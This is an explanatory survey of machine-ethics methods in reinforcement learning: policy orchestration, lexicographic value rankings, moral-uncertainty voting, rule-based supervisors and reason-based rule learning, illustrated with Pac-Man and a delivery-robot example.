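A designer can train a separate policy on each reward, instead of adding the two rewards, and have a component called the orchestrator choose which policy controls the agent at every step. Noothigattu and colleagues introduced this approach, policy orchestration, in 2018 with the Pac-Man agents described earlier.

The paper gives three reasons for not relying on the norm policy alone. First, people who demonstrate a norm well may do the task badly. Second, an agent that combines the two policies may find better behaviour than any demonstrator showed. Third, some situations are too dangerous or too costly to demonstrate, and the agent can use the task policy in those.

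### How the orchestrator learns

The method has four steps:

1. Train a task policy on the game's score.
2. Fit a norm reward to the demonstrations, and train a norm policy on it.
3. At each moment of play, have the orchestrator pick one of the two policies and carry out the action that policy recommends.
4. Score the result on both rewards, and update the orchestrator's estimate for the policy it picked.

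The two policies stay fixed during the last two steps, and only the orchestrator learns. It is a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that takes in a description of the situation, picks one of several options and then receives the score for that option only. In Pac-Man, the description consisted of a constant and the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. For each policy, the orchestrator fits a straight line that predicts the score from this distance.

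An ordinary bandit treats every choice as a separate event, but a move in Pac-Man affects the rest of the game. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore added the value of the next state, V(s′), which is the average discounted return that a policy would earn from there onwards:

score = w × [r_norm + γV_norm(s′)] + (1 − w) × [r_task + γV_task(s′)]

Here r_norm and r_task are the two rewards for the current step, γ is the discount factor and *w* is the trade-off weight on the norm. V_norm is the value assuming that the norm policy controls the agent for the rest of the game, and V_task is the value assuming that the task policy does. The orchestrator should always pick the task policy when *w* is 0 and the norm policy when *w* is 1.

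While it is learning, the orchestrator has to try both policies without wasting too many moves on the worse one, so it uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible scores for each policy, draws one score at random from each range, and picks the policy with the higher draw. Suppose its estimates are 3 for one policy and 2 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. It then picks the policy with the lower estimate about 24% of the time. Once experience has narrowed both standard deviations to 0.2, it picks that policy about once in 5,000 times.

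### An abrupt change in Pac-Man

The norm policy is the agent trained on the blended reward alone. It averaged 1,268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. The task policy averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 test games, and its best score was 2,144, close to the maximum of 2,170. Obeying the norm lowers that maximum by up to 800 points.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of many weights, then tested each orchestrator on 100 more games. At weights up to 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

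*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter version of the study, reports that the orchestrator settled into a regular pattern at moderate weights above the tipping point. It used the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, which makes the ghosts edible for 40 frames. It then used the norm policy until the effect wore off, and went back to the task policy. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while the ghosts are edible.

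However, the researchers made the pattern easy to find by describing each situation with the one feature that determines whether a violation is possible. To do the same for a delivery robot, its designers would have to supply the distance to the nearest flower bed, so they would already have to know that the norm concerned flower beds.

The researchers don't derive the tipping point, but a rough calculation, which is not theirs, comes close to it. On the rescaled norm reward described earlier, eating a ghost was worth about −930, compared with +200 on the task reward. Counting only these immediate rewards, a ghost is worth eating as long as

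200(1 − w) − 930w > 0, so w < 200/1,130 ≈ 0.18

Every ghost has the same two values, so once the weight passes the threshold, the agent should stop eating all of them.

The observed threshold is somewhat higher, and would match this calculation if eating a ghost were worth roughly 260 points to the task instead of 200. The calculation leaves out the dots and time gained or lost in a chase, the orchestrator's averaging over all moments when a ghost is equally far away, and the values of the next states. The next-state values probably raise the threshold. While Pac-Man is chasing a ghost, V_task already includes the points for eating it, but V_norm excludes the penalty because the norm policy would turn aside in time. The penalty therefore enters the score only on the step when Pac-Man eats the ghost.

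### Valuing a future that won't happen

The same mismatch can cause worse problems than a shifted threshold. Each value is calculated as if one policy will stay in control, but an orchestrator is meant to switch between policies.

Suppose the delivery robot uses the scoring formula with a weight of 0.6 and no discounting. The first step of the short route leads to the edge of the flower bed, the next two cross it, and the fourth reaches the door. At the start, the task policy recommends stepping to the edge. From there it would need three more steps, for a task return of 7, while the norm policy would turn back and break no norm. The score for stepping to the edge is therefore

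0.6 × (0 + 0) + 0.4 × (−1 + 7) = 2.4

The same formula gives the other scores:

| Position | Task policy's step | Norm policy's step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | To the edge of the bed: 2.4 | Onto the paving: 1.6 |
| Edge of the bed | Onto the flowers: 1.6 | Back to the start: 2.0 |

At the start, the orchestrator picks the task policy, and at the edge it picks the norm policy, so the robot walks back and forth and never delivers the parcel. The 7 points that made the edge attractive are available only if the task policy keeps control and crosses the flowers. Over the whole trip, the paved route has a weighted return of 1.2 and the short route has 0, so a robot trained on the weighted sum of the rewards would take the paved route.

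This orchestrator also switches routes at too high a weight. The paving becomes the better route at a weight of 0.43, but the robot keeps crossing the flowers until the weight reaches 0.5. The discrepancy in Pac-Man is in the same direction.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this error in agents that sum action values from separately trained components. They show that if each component's values are calculated as if it will choose all later actions, the sum overestimates the value of states where the components favour different actions. Suppose an agent can reach either of two goals in one step, each goal is worth 1 point, and reaching one ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 points, because each component's estimate is based on going to its own goal next. Going to either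 goal is worth only 1 point, so the agent waits forever.

The researchers observed this in a simulated game where an agent collected fruit in a maze while avoiding ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 solved the problem, but a factor that low gives distant rewards almost no weight, and the agent did badly when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

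Ecoffet and Lehman found a moral version of the error in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Their simulated agent could save people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first it had to lie to the guard protecting him. One component of the agent counted only the people harmed, while another also penalized lying and, much more heavily, pushing. With values learned in the usual way, the first component often won the vote on lying because its values were calculated as if the push would follow. It then lost the vote on pushing, so the agent lied without saving anyone.

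The remedy is to calculate each value under the policy the combined agent actually follows. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a method called Q-decomposition did this in 2003. After Ecoffet and Lehman made a similar change, their agent stopped telling pointless lies, except in rare cases that they attribute to unstable training. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent using such values converges on the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards, provided that every component observes the full state.

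With this remedy, the values depend on when the orchestrator switches, so the designer can't reuse the ones learned with the two original policies and has to learn new ones for each weight. Pac-Man didn't obviously need the remedy, since the agent kept scoring points whichever policy was in control. But the task policy probably steers toward capsules partly because they make ghosts edible, and the norm policy takes over before Pac-Man can eat a ghost.

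### Combining recordings, rewards or policies

Noothigattu and colleagues identify three places where a designer can combine the task with the norm, but they do not test these alternatives against one another.

| What the designer combines | How | What a new weight requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Generate trajectories with the task policy, pool them with the norm demonstrations and fit one reward to both | A new mixture, a new reward and a new policy |
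| Rewards | Add the norm reward to the task reward and train one policy | A new policy |
| Policies | Train one policy on each reward and switch between them | A new orchestrator |

Pooling recordings seems the least attractive option, because one reward then has to fit trajectories from two policies with different aims. Suppose a designer pools 100 robot trips across the flower bed with 100 walks round it. In the maximum-entropy model, the penalty that best fits this mixture is about 1.4 per cell. That makes the short route worth 3.1 and the paved route 3, so a robot maximising the fitted reward would cross the bed on every trip, although half the recordings avoid it. Pooling also replaces the exact task reward with an estimate.

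Adding the rewards lets the agent plan a whole trajectory for both objectives. An orchestrator can produce a trajectory that neither policy would have followed alone by switching partway, but at each step it can only pick an action that one of its policies recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same flaw in voting systems that pick one moral theory at random and follow it. If three actions score 0 and 100, 99 and 99, and 100 and 0 under two theories, such a system never selects the middle action, even though it scores almost as high as the best action under each theory.

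Switching between policies is more convenient when the weight is uncertain. Training an orchestrator in Pac-Man took 100 games and left the two underlying policies unchanged. A designer can also replace one policy, for example after collecting better demonstrations, without retraining the other.

### What the log explains

Noothigattu and colleagues combined policies mainly for transparency. They point out that when an agent has a single policy, as Wu and Lin's does, observers can't tell whether an action served the task or the norm, whereas an orchestrator records which policy it used at each step. They also say their orchestrator shows why it made each choice. This is true of the Pac-Man version, whose two straight lines show how the distance to an edible ghost affects the choice.

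Such a log would help locate faults. If Pac-Man eats a ghost while the task policy is in control, the orchestrator should have switched to the norm policy. If the norm policy is in control, the fault lies in that policy or in its learned reward.

But the log doesn't show why the chosen policy prefers its action. Suppose the norm policy turned left with an edible ghost three squares away. Pac-Man may have been avoiding the ghost or going for a dot, since the learned norm reward also gives points for dots and winning. The label "norm policy" only identifies which policy chose the action, and it is even less informative when both policies recommend turning left.

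In this experiment an engineer could also inspect the task policy, because it calculates its action values from a few named features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. A policy stored in a large neural network would be much harder to inspect, and an orchestrator that took camera images as input would no longer have readable lines.

### An orchestrator modelled on human choice

People don't always weigh a goal against a rule by a fixed formula. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, tried to build an orchestrator that makes trade-offs as people do. They first learned a penalty for each constraint from demonstrations, with the task reward held fixed, and trained one policy with the penalties and one without. They then compared three ways of choosing each action:

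- The greedy orchestrator takes the action with the highest value under either policy.
- The weighted average turns each policy's values into probabilities, averages them using the trade-off weight and draws an action at random.
- The third orchestrator uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which attention moves back and forth between considerations while preferences build up.

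In the psychological model, the weight sets how often attention falls on the task or the norm. In each round, an action gains preference if it is better than the average alternative for the one receiving attention, and loses preference if it is worse. Similar actions also suppress each other. After a number of rounds, the model selects the action with the most accumulated preference.

This model can reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option over two extremes. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the norm policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies leaves the middle action at 1/3. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so they can't both be less likely than the middle one. The psychological model can make the middle action the most likely.

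Glazier and colleagues tested the orchestrators in 100 random grid worlds, where 10% of actions failed and led to a random move. At every weight they tried, the psychological model took shorter paths than the weighted average and violated fewer constraints. Part of this advantage may come from acting less randomly. When all the weight is on one policy, the psychological model always takes that policy's best action, while the weighted average samples from the policy's probabilities and sometimes takes a poor action. A weighted average that always took its most probable action would be a fairer comparison.

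The experiment also provides little evidence about people, because an optimal program produced the demonstrations and Glazier and colleagues measured how closely each orchestrator matched it. They left tests with human decision-makers for future work.

### Mixing action probabilities after training

A designer may want to correct an agent that somebody has already trained on the task alone. Mujtaba and colleagues did this in 2025 on ten MACHIAVELLI games by mixing probabilities at the moment of action:

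P(action) = (1 − α) × P_task(action) + α × P_critic(action)

P_task comes from the trained agent's action values. P_critic comes from a classifier and gives higher probability to actions that look less like a given kind of violation. The share α sets the trade-off between the two policies. A designer can change α or the kind of violation from one game to the next without retraining anything.

With equal shares, the agent's points fell from 29.67% of the maximum to 15.6%, and its violations fell from 162.05 to 100.1, about the level of random play. An agent trained with the artificial conscience described earlier did better overall, with 27.65% of the points and 105.70 violations.

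Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the critic so that it favoured violations, and this test makes the main result look weaker. The totals below are averages over agents that each targeted one kind of violation.

| Critic's share α | Points, steered away | Violations, steered away | Points, steered towards | Violations, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 19.3 | 107.8 |
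| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 17.1 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 15.6 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 109.8 |

Even when the critic encouraged violations, the total stayed far below the original agent's 162.05. At a share of 0.2, the total was almost the same whether the critic encouraged or discouraged violations. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disrupting the agent's play, which also lowers its score, rather than from moral guidance. Mixing in random actions instead of the critic's would show how much disruption alone reduces violations.

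The critic could control the particular violation it targeted. At a share of 0.8, deception scored 70.58 when the critic discouraged it and 158.80 when the critic encouraged it. But the critic had no useful effect on unfairness, which scored 103.12 when discouraged and 101.58 when encouraged. Its classifier for unfairness was only 67% accurate.

The method can also undo earlier training. When the agent trained with an artificial conscience was steered towards deception, its deception score rose to 162.13, higher than that of the agent trained only on points. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as flexibility, since designers may need to reverse a mistaken norm. It also means anyone who can change the critic's target can remove the protection that the earlier training provided.

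Mixing probabilities can't forbid anything unless the critic has full control. If the trained agent would trespass with a probability of 0.9 and the critic's share is 0.5, the mixed policy still trespasses at least 45% of the time, however low a probability the critic gives to trespassing. Even an action with a 1% chance at each step has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 300 steps. Ecoffet and Lehman make this objection to any system that repeatedly chooses at random among moral views, because it will eventually take an action that is disastrous under nearly all of them.

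### Several ethical policies and a guard

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) proposes a guard that first removes every action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router would then choose between a policy trained for consistent good character and one trained for the best overall outcomes, with a safe fallback. The router would learn when to switch by interacting with other agents, in training that rewards long-term cooperation and a good reputation.

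The guard would fix the weakness of mixed probabilities, since a prohibited action would have zero probability as long as the rules cover it. The router is more speculative. Ghasemi and Crowley, who made the proposal, haven't built a system that switches between the two policies, and they leave open whether one can do so effectively. They suggest testing whether the agent still behaves well when its incentives change or it has to work with new partners.

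They also ask whether such designs can ultimately avoid reducing ethics to a single number. Noothigattu and colleagues' orchestrator does not, because although it keeps the two policies separate, it learns when to use each from a weighted sum of their rewards and values.

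## Settling conflicts by priority, vote or reason

The Pac-Man orchestrator decides when to follow the norm by means of a trade-off weight, so someone still has to choose the weight. Other systems rank the objectives, let them vote or reason about which duty applies. The delivery robot can face three kinds of conflict:

- **Norm against task:** the short route saves three steps but crosses the flower bed.
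- **Norm against norm:** a wheelchair is coming along the paving, and the robot can let it pass only by driving onto the flowers.
- **Learned norm against written rule:** a bylaw bans robots from the road, but the recordings show people stepping into the road to get round a crowd at a bus stop.

A violation budget deals with a norm that conflicts with the task, and MORAL's questions to a person can settle conflicts among several norms.

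### A ranking that produces its own weight

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ranking of values, such as safety first, then comfort, then achievement. Achievement means doing the agent's own job, so its reward is the task reward. Achievement can never rank first, because the researchers hold that the end doesn't justify the means. Every other value has its own norm reward, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones.

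The ranking compares policies lexicographically, so the policy with the highest return on the most important value wins, and lower values only break ties. In one of the researchers' examples, with the most important value listed first, an action worth (8, 1, −2) beats one worth (2, 5, 3) despite doing worse on the other two values. An action worth (8, 4, 3) beats both.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for weights that make the winner under the ranking also win under a weighted sum. In the example, weights of 4, 3 and 1 do this, giving totals of 47, 33 and 26.

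With one norm and one task, the calculation is short. Keep the task reward as it is and multiply the norm reward by *m*. Any policy that does worse on the norm than the winner may gain some task return in exchange, and *m* has to be large enough to cancel the best such bargain:

m > maximum of (task return gained / norm return given up)

The maximum covers every starting state and every policy that falls short on the norm. For the robot, the best bargain is to take the short route instead of the paved one:

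m > (6 − 3) / (0 − (−4)) = 0.75

With a multiplier of 0.8, the short route is worth 2.8 and the paved route 3. The gravel route is just as good for the flowers as the paved one, but the robot takes the paved route because it earns more task reward. The threshold multiplier of 0.75 is equivalent to the norm weight of 3/7 found earlier, since 3/7 is 0.75 times the 4/7 left for the task. But the designer no longer has to train agents at several weights and compare them, because the ranking determines which weights work.

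With more values, the proof works upwards from the bottom of the ranking. It merges the lower values into one reward, using weights already found for them, and then calculates how much the next value needs. The practical algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for some set of positive weights.
2. Pick the one that comes first under the ranking.
3. Fix the task's weight at 1 and use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find weights that make this policy beat all the others.

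### Conditions and costs of the guarantee

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, policies that depend only on the current state, and a complete ranking. Finiteness matters because it limits how much task reward the robot can gain per unit of norm penalty. Suppose the robot could clip any fraction *x* of a flower-bed cell, for a norm penalty of 2*x*, and save one step however small *x* was. The multiplier would have to exceed 1/(2*x*), which grows without limit as *x* shrinks, so no single multiplier would work for every *x*.

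The guarantee also applies only to the norm reward, which may differ from the norm itself, and a strict ranking magnifies small errors in a learned reward. If a norm model mistakenly gives the paved route −0.01 and the gravel route 0, the multiplier must exceed (3 − 1)/0.01 = 200, and the robot would take the gravel route, driving two extra steps on every trip because of noise. Designers should probably round tiny penalties to zero before ranking learned rewards.

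Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated street. A car earned 14 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for every other step. It lost 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bump. Two pedestrians chose at random which crosswalk to use. The algorithm found 14 candidate policies and picked one with a task return of 6 and no losses on safety or comfort. A basic learning algorithm then converged on this policy. A car that pursued only the task earned 10, with losses of 20 and 7.5 on the two norms. (The paper is inconsistent about which loss belongs to safety.)

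The car therefore lost 4 points by following both norms. But one policy satisfied both safety and comfort completely, so the two norms never conflicted. Swapping their ranks would have selected the same policy, so the test shows only how the method handles conflicts between a norm and the task. The ranking can't be inferred from the computed weights either, because comfort received 0.75 and safety 0.55, although safety ranked higher.

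*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, reports that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values. If the task were ranked above comfort, for example, the car would accept any number of bumps to arrive sooner.

Finding the candidate policies takes nearly all the computing time. The 2023 study measured this in artificial grid worlds with one dimension per value. With seven cells per dimension, the average times were:

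| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value also multiplies the number of states by seven, so these times don't show how much time the extra values alone add. Once the candidates are known, applying a new ranking takes only milliseconds, which is convenient if a town changes its priorities. However, a real street has far more states than any of these grids.

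Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try to make the approach more practical in two 2025 papers. In *Safety embedding*, they use deep reinforcement learning, which stores what the agent learns in neural networks, to put safety above the task with less computation. They describe this as work in progress. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* presents an approximate method for several agents that pursue their own goals while respecting one moral value.

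### Votes between moral theories

A ranking requires people to agree on what comes first. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* covers cases where they disagree. Ecoffet and Lehman give each moral theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the credences add up to 1. A designer could set them from personal belief or a survey of the people affected.

The simplest approach weights each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results. This works only if the rewards are in comparable units. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that an exchange rate exists between, for example, a theory that counts the people harmed and a theory that forbids lying.

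They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers, a principle they call proportional say. They develop two voting schemes from it.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program gets the same budget of votes for an episode and can cast them for or against any action at any step. It learns to vote to get the most reward by its theory's standards. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence of its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

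Variance voting does not allow strategic voting. For each theory, it subtracts the average value of the available actions from each action's value, then divides by the typical spread of that theory's values. A theory that uses a larger scale has a proportionally larger spread, so the division cancels the difference in scale. The spread is averaged over all the situations the agent encounters, so a decision with unusually high stakes for a theory still counts for more than a routine one.

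The choice of scheme matters a lot when the robot meets the wheelchair. Suppose the robot can stay on the paving and block the wheelchair, squeeze along the edge of the flower bed, or drive onto the bed. One norm, with a credence of 0.6, protects the flowers. The other, with a credence of 0.4, requires giving way and happens to use larger units.

| Option | Flower norm | Give-way norm | Credence-weighted sum | Variance vote |
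|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the paving | 0 | −40 | −16 | 0.04 |
| Squeeze along the edge | −1 | −10 | −4.6 | 0.39 |
| Drive onto the bed | −4 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.43 |

The weighted sum sends the robot onto the bed, because the give-way norm's scores are on a scale large enough to offset its lower credence. Under Nash voting, each norm's whole voting budget goes to its highest-scoring option. The robot stays on the paving, because the norm that supports this has a credence of 0.6, against 0.4 for the give-way norm. Variance voting picks the edge, which is nearly acceptable under both norms.

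Ecoffet and Lehman identify two flaws in Nash voting. It can't choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, such as squeezing along the edge. It can also be insensitive to stakes, because the learning program that votes for a theory gains nothing by saving votes in an episode where little is at stake for that theory. In simulated trolley problems, they could produce cases of both flaws that seemed unacceptable. The learning programs also often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

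Variance voting, however, can change its choice when the robot gains an option that is no better than an existing one on either norm. Suppose the robot could also flatten the entire bed, which scores −40 on the flower norm and 0 on giving way. This scores no better on either norm than driving across the bed normally, but including it raises the flower norm's spread from 1.7 to 16.7. The normalized difference between clipping the edge and crossing the bed then becomes very small. The totals become 0.43 for the edge and 0.57 for the bed, so the robot drives onto the flowers.

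In the trolley experiments, Nash voting was less affected by such irrelevant options. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some weakness of this sort is unavoidable. If a voting system without randomness ignores irrelevant options and never picks an action that every theory ranks below another, one theory must determine every decision.

Proportional say is attractive for learned norm rewards because their scales are arbitrary. It is less attractive when one norm matters more than another, since a rule against dropping litter and a rule against injuring people get the same influence if they have the same credence. A designer who wants injuries to count for more has to raise that norm's credence, even if nobody doubts either rule. Ecoffet and Lehman also show that once the spreads stop changing, variance voting amounts to a weighted sum in which each weight is the credence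 divided by the spread. The credences then serve as trade-off weights that are easier to interpret because the units no longer affect them.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) combines a ranking with this kind of uncertainty. It lets people rank moral theories and allows ties, so nobody has to invent an order between two that seem equally important. The planner considers each possible outcome of an action. If another action could have led to an ethically better outcome, that counts as an objection, and the planner chooses the action whose outcomes are least open to objection. For example, the wheelchair user missing a bus would count against blocking the wheelchair, and a crushed nest would count against driving onto the bed.

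### Written rules as a filter

When a written rule conflicts with a learned norm, implemented systems usually give priority to the rule. HAVA does so by replacing any forbidden action before the learned norms affect the agent's reputation. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes another example, a "normative supervisor" that Neufeld and colleagues developed in 2021 and 2022. The supervisor stores norms written in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. At each step it removes the actions they forbid, and the trained agent chooses from the rest.

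With the bylaw in its norm base, such a supervisor would keep the robot behind the crowd at the bus stop, whatever the recordings show and however late the parcel is. The robot can't choose an action that isn't available, however high the task reward. This protection also doesn't depend on the norm model, so an error in that model can't put the robot in the road.

The drawback is that the rules need to be right in advance. If roadworks close the pavement and a police officer waves everyone into the road, the supervisor will stop the robot from entering the road unless someone has written that exception into the rules. Baum and colleagues object that rules imposed from above also leave the agent less able to justify its actions. They propose an agent that learns its rules and priorities one case at a time.

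### From a complaint to a changed priority

Baum and colleagues illustrate their design with a grid world in which an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People wander and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent enters a bridge cell where someone is standing, that person falls in.

The agent's rules each connect a fact to a duty. One says that if a person is on the bridge, the agent should wait. The other says that if a person is drowning, the agent should rescue them. A rule can also have priority over another. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as defaults, meaning conclusions that hold unless a stronger reason defeats them. At each step, the agent does the following:

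1. It finds the rules whose facts are present.
2. It checks whether any single action would serve all the resulting duties.
3. If none would, it drops the rules that lose to a higher-priority rule. If this doesn't settle the matter, it picks one consistent set of duties at random.
4. It removes every action that doesn't serve the remaining duties, and its trained policy chooses from what is left.

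Suppose the agent knows both rules but has no priority between them. One person is drowning, and another is standing on the bridge between the agent and the water's edge. The agent can begin a rescue only by stepping down towards the bridge, which the waiting rule forbids. It picks between the rules at random and happens to choose waiting. It could then move left, right or up, or try to pull someone out of an adjacent cell, where there is nobody, but it stays still.

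A moral judge, which may be a person or a program, now tells the agent that it should have carried out a rescue, and gives the reason that someone was drowning. The agent already has a rule for this, so it only adds a priority, placing rescue above waiting. The next time someone is on the bridge while someone is drowning, the duty to wait no longer applies and the agent steps down. When someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, it still waits. If the judge had given a reason that the agent had no rule for, the agent would have added the rule as well.

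The agent would have learned from a score that it did badly, but not which fact mattered. Because the feedback specifies the fact, the lesson applies wherever the same fact is present. People also find this kind of criticism natural to give.

In this example, the agent has to knock the person on the bridge into the same dangerous water to reach the drowning person. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, says that an agent that does so because of this priority is arguably reasoning soundly. Its reasoning would be unsound under many rule-based moral theories, which hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave open which choice is right and require only that the agent's reasons justify its action. The justification can therefore be no better than the reasons and priorities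 that the judge supplied.

Contradictory judges would also break the method. If a second judge complains that the agent should have waited, the agent will rank waiting above rescue while still ranking rescue above waiting. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. They also assume that the agent receives the relevant facts as labels and knows which actions begin each duty. Learning either would be hard on a real street.

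The 2024 paper contains no experiments, but Dargasz built a first prototype for her master's thesis. In the prototype, a filter enforces the ban on pushing people, because a ban only requires removing actions. A neural network learns to carry out rescues, which take a sequence of actions. Dargasz reports that the agent learned its rules from feedback and followed them, and she compares it with an agent trained by the multi-objective approach.

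The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the prototype shows that an agent can recover rules its designers already had, but not that people's complaints would produce a sensible set of rules. Dargasz also considers the objection that such reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. In this design, a fact is either present or absent, so a swimmer with a slight chance of getting into difficulty triggers either the full duty of rescue or none, depending on how someone defines "drowning".

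### Urgent medicine and the flower bed

Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed rankings of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues because the importance of a moral consideration depends on the situation. They use the familiar case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but passes a drowning child on the way. The child's welfare obviously matters more than the promise. But a promise might well matter more than sparing a child slight discomfort, and a complete ranking of values can't represent this reversal.

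Suppose the delivery robot is carrying urgent medicine, and each step now incurs a penalty of 20 points instead of 1. Crossing the flower bed saves three steps, or 60 points, so the multiplier needed to enforce the ranking rises from 0.75 to 60/4 = 15. Because the calculation covers every state, a robot that carries both medicine and ordinary parcels gets a multiplier above 15 and goes round the flower bed even with medicine. If the designer had kept a multiplier of 0.8, the robot would have crossed with the medicine, but only because the weight was too small to enforce the ranking.

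The designer could add health as a value ranked above the flowers, with a penalty on health for every step the medicine is delayed. The robot would then cross the bed. But it would also flatten 20 cells to save a single step, because no amount of damage to a lower value can outweigh a gain on a higher one.

A reason-based robot could start with one rule, to keep off flower beds. After it carries medicine around a bed on the paving, a judge says that it should have taken the quickest route because the medicine was urgent. The robot adds this as a rule and gives it priority over the first. From then on, it crosses the bed with urgent medicine and goes around with everything else. It keeps the first rule, so it can report that the flowers were a reason not to cross, but the urgent delivery took priority. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same point about the promise, which remains a reason even when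 the child's life outweighs it. This is why the rescuer still owes the friend an apology.

This answers their objection only in part. Horty's logic, in the version Baum and colleagues use, also has fixed priorities. The robot's new rule applies whether the bed is two cells wide or 20, until a judge complains again and names a further fact, such as a large bed. Context enters through the facts that trigger the rules, and a ranking can use such facts too. A designer could rank serious harm from late medicine above the flowers and minor inconvenience below them. That would handle the child and the promise as well, but the designer would have to think of the distinctions beforehand, whereas a judge can add them as cases arise.

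Knoks and Slavkovik count the task as self-interest, so they also question its place in a ranking of moral values. If the task ranks above comfort, the agent will sometimes choose its own advantage over a moral consideration. Ranking it last avoids this, but the agent must then give up any amount of task reward for the smallest improvement on any norm.

The main argument for a fixed ranking is that engineers can verify it. With a finite model of the street, they can list the candidate policies, check that the ranking selects the right one, and know before deployment that no task reward in the model will change the result. Learned exceptions depend on a trustworthy judge. Someone has to decide which medicine is urgent, and anyone who can apply that label can send the robot through the flowers whenever a delivery is late. A judge's mistake also lasts, because the robot stores it as a priority.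 Engineers can reduce the danger by reviewing the rules, which are easy to read, and requiring approval for further changes.

How much that danger matters depends on the norm. A wrongly granted exception to the flower-bed rule damages a few plants, so it makes sense to let a judge refine the rule as complaints come in. A wrong exception to the rule against running into pedestrians could kill someone, so a verified ranking seems better there, even though it will occasionally forbid something a sensible person would allow.

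## Testing whether the learned norm carries over to new situations

A norm model learned on one street has to work on the next one too, where nobody has recorded any walks. Sending the delivery robot to a random new street and counting its violations is a poor test, because many things differ at once and any of them could explain a violation. It is more informative to change one thing at a time:

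| What changes | Example | A failure | Control for the norm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | The flower bed is on the other side of the street | The robot avoids the bed's old position and drives through the flowers | Calculate the best route on the new street from the learned reward. If it also crosses the flowers, the norm model failed. |
| Dynamics | Ice makes the wheels slip | The robot drives close to the bed and slides in | Train one agent on the learned reward and another on the correct one, both on ice. If only the first slides in, the norm model failed. |
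| Task reward | Each step costs 2 points instead of 1 | The robot crosses a bed that people in an equal hurry still avoid | Record people in that hurry. If they cross less often than the norm model predicts, it failed. |
| Objects or people | A child has made a chalk drawing on the pavement | The robot drives over the drawing | Score two recordings that differ only in the drawing. If the scores are equal, the norm model failed. |

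These controls are necessary because a policy can fail even when the norm model is right. Most of them need a test world in which the designers already know the right answer. If the policy has only memorised the turns of one street, training a new policy on the same norm reward solves the problem. If the new policy still breaks the norm, but one trained on the correct reward follows it, the norm model is at fault. Scoring recordings is quicker because it needs no training, but the recordings may not contain the errors that an agent would find by searching for reward.

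### When following the norm costs more

With a penalty of 2 per flower-bed cell, the short route is worth 2 and the paved route 3, so the robot takes the paved route. If roadworks lengthen the paved route from 7 steps to 10, its value falls to 0. The gravel route is worth 1 and the short route is still worth 2, so the robot crosses the flower bed. Doubling the points lost per step on the original street would have the same effect. In both cases, the paved route earns 6 fewer points of task reward than the short one, while the total penalty for crossing the flower bed is only 4.

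Whether this is a failure depends on what people would do, which the original recordings may not show. If every walker took the 7-step route, the recordings show only that the penalty for crossing the bed is at least 1.5 per cell, the lower limit found earlier. The maximum-entropy model can't narrow that range, because a larger penalty always makes walks that never cross the bed more probable.

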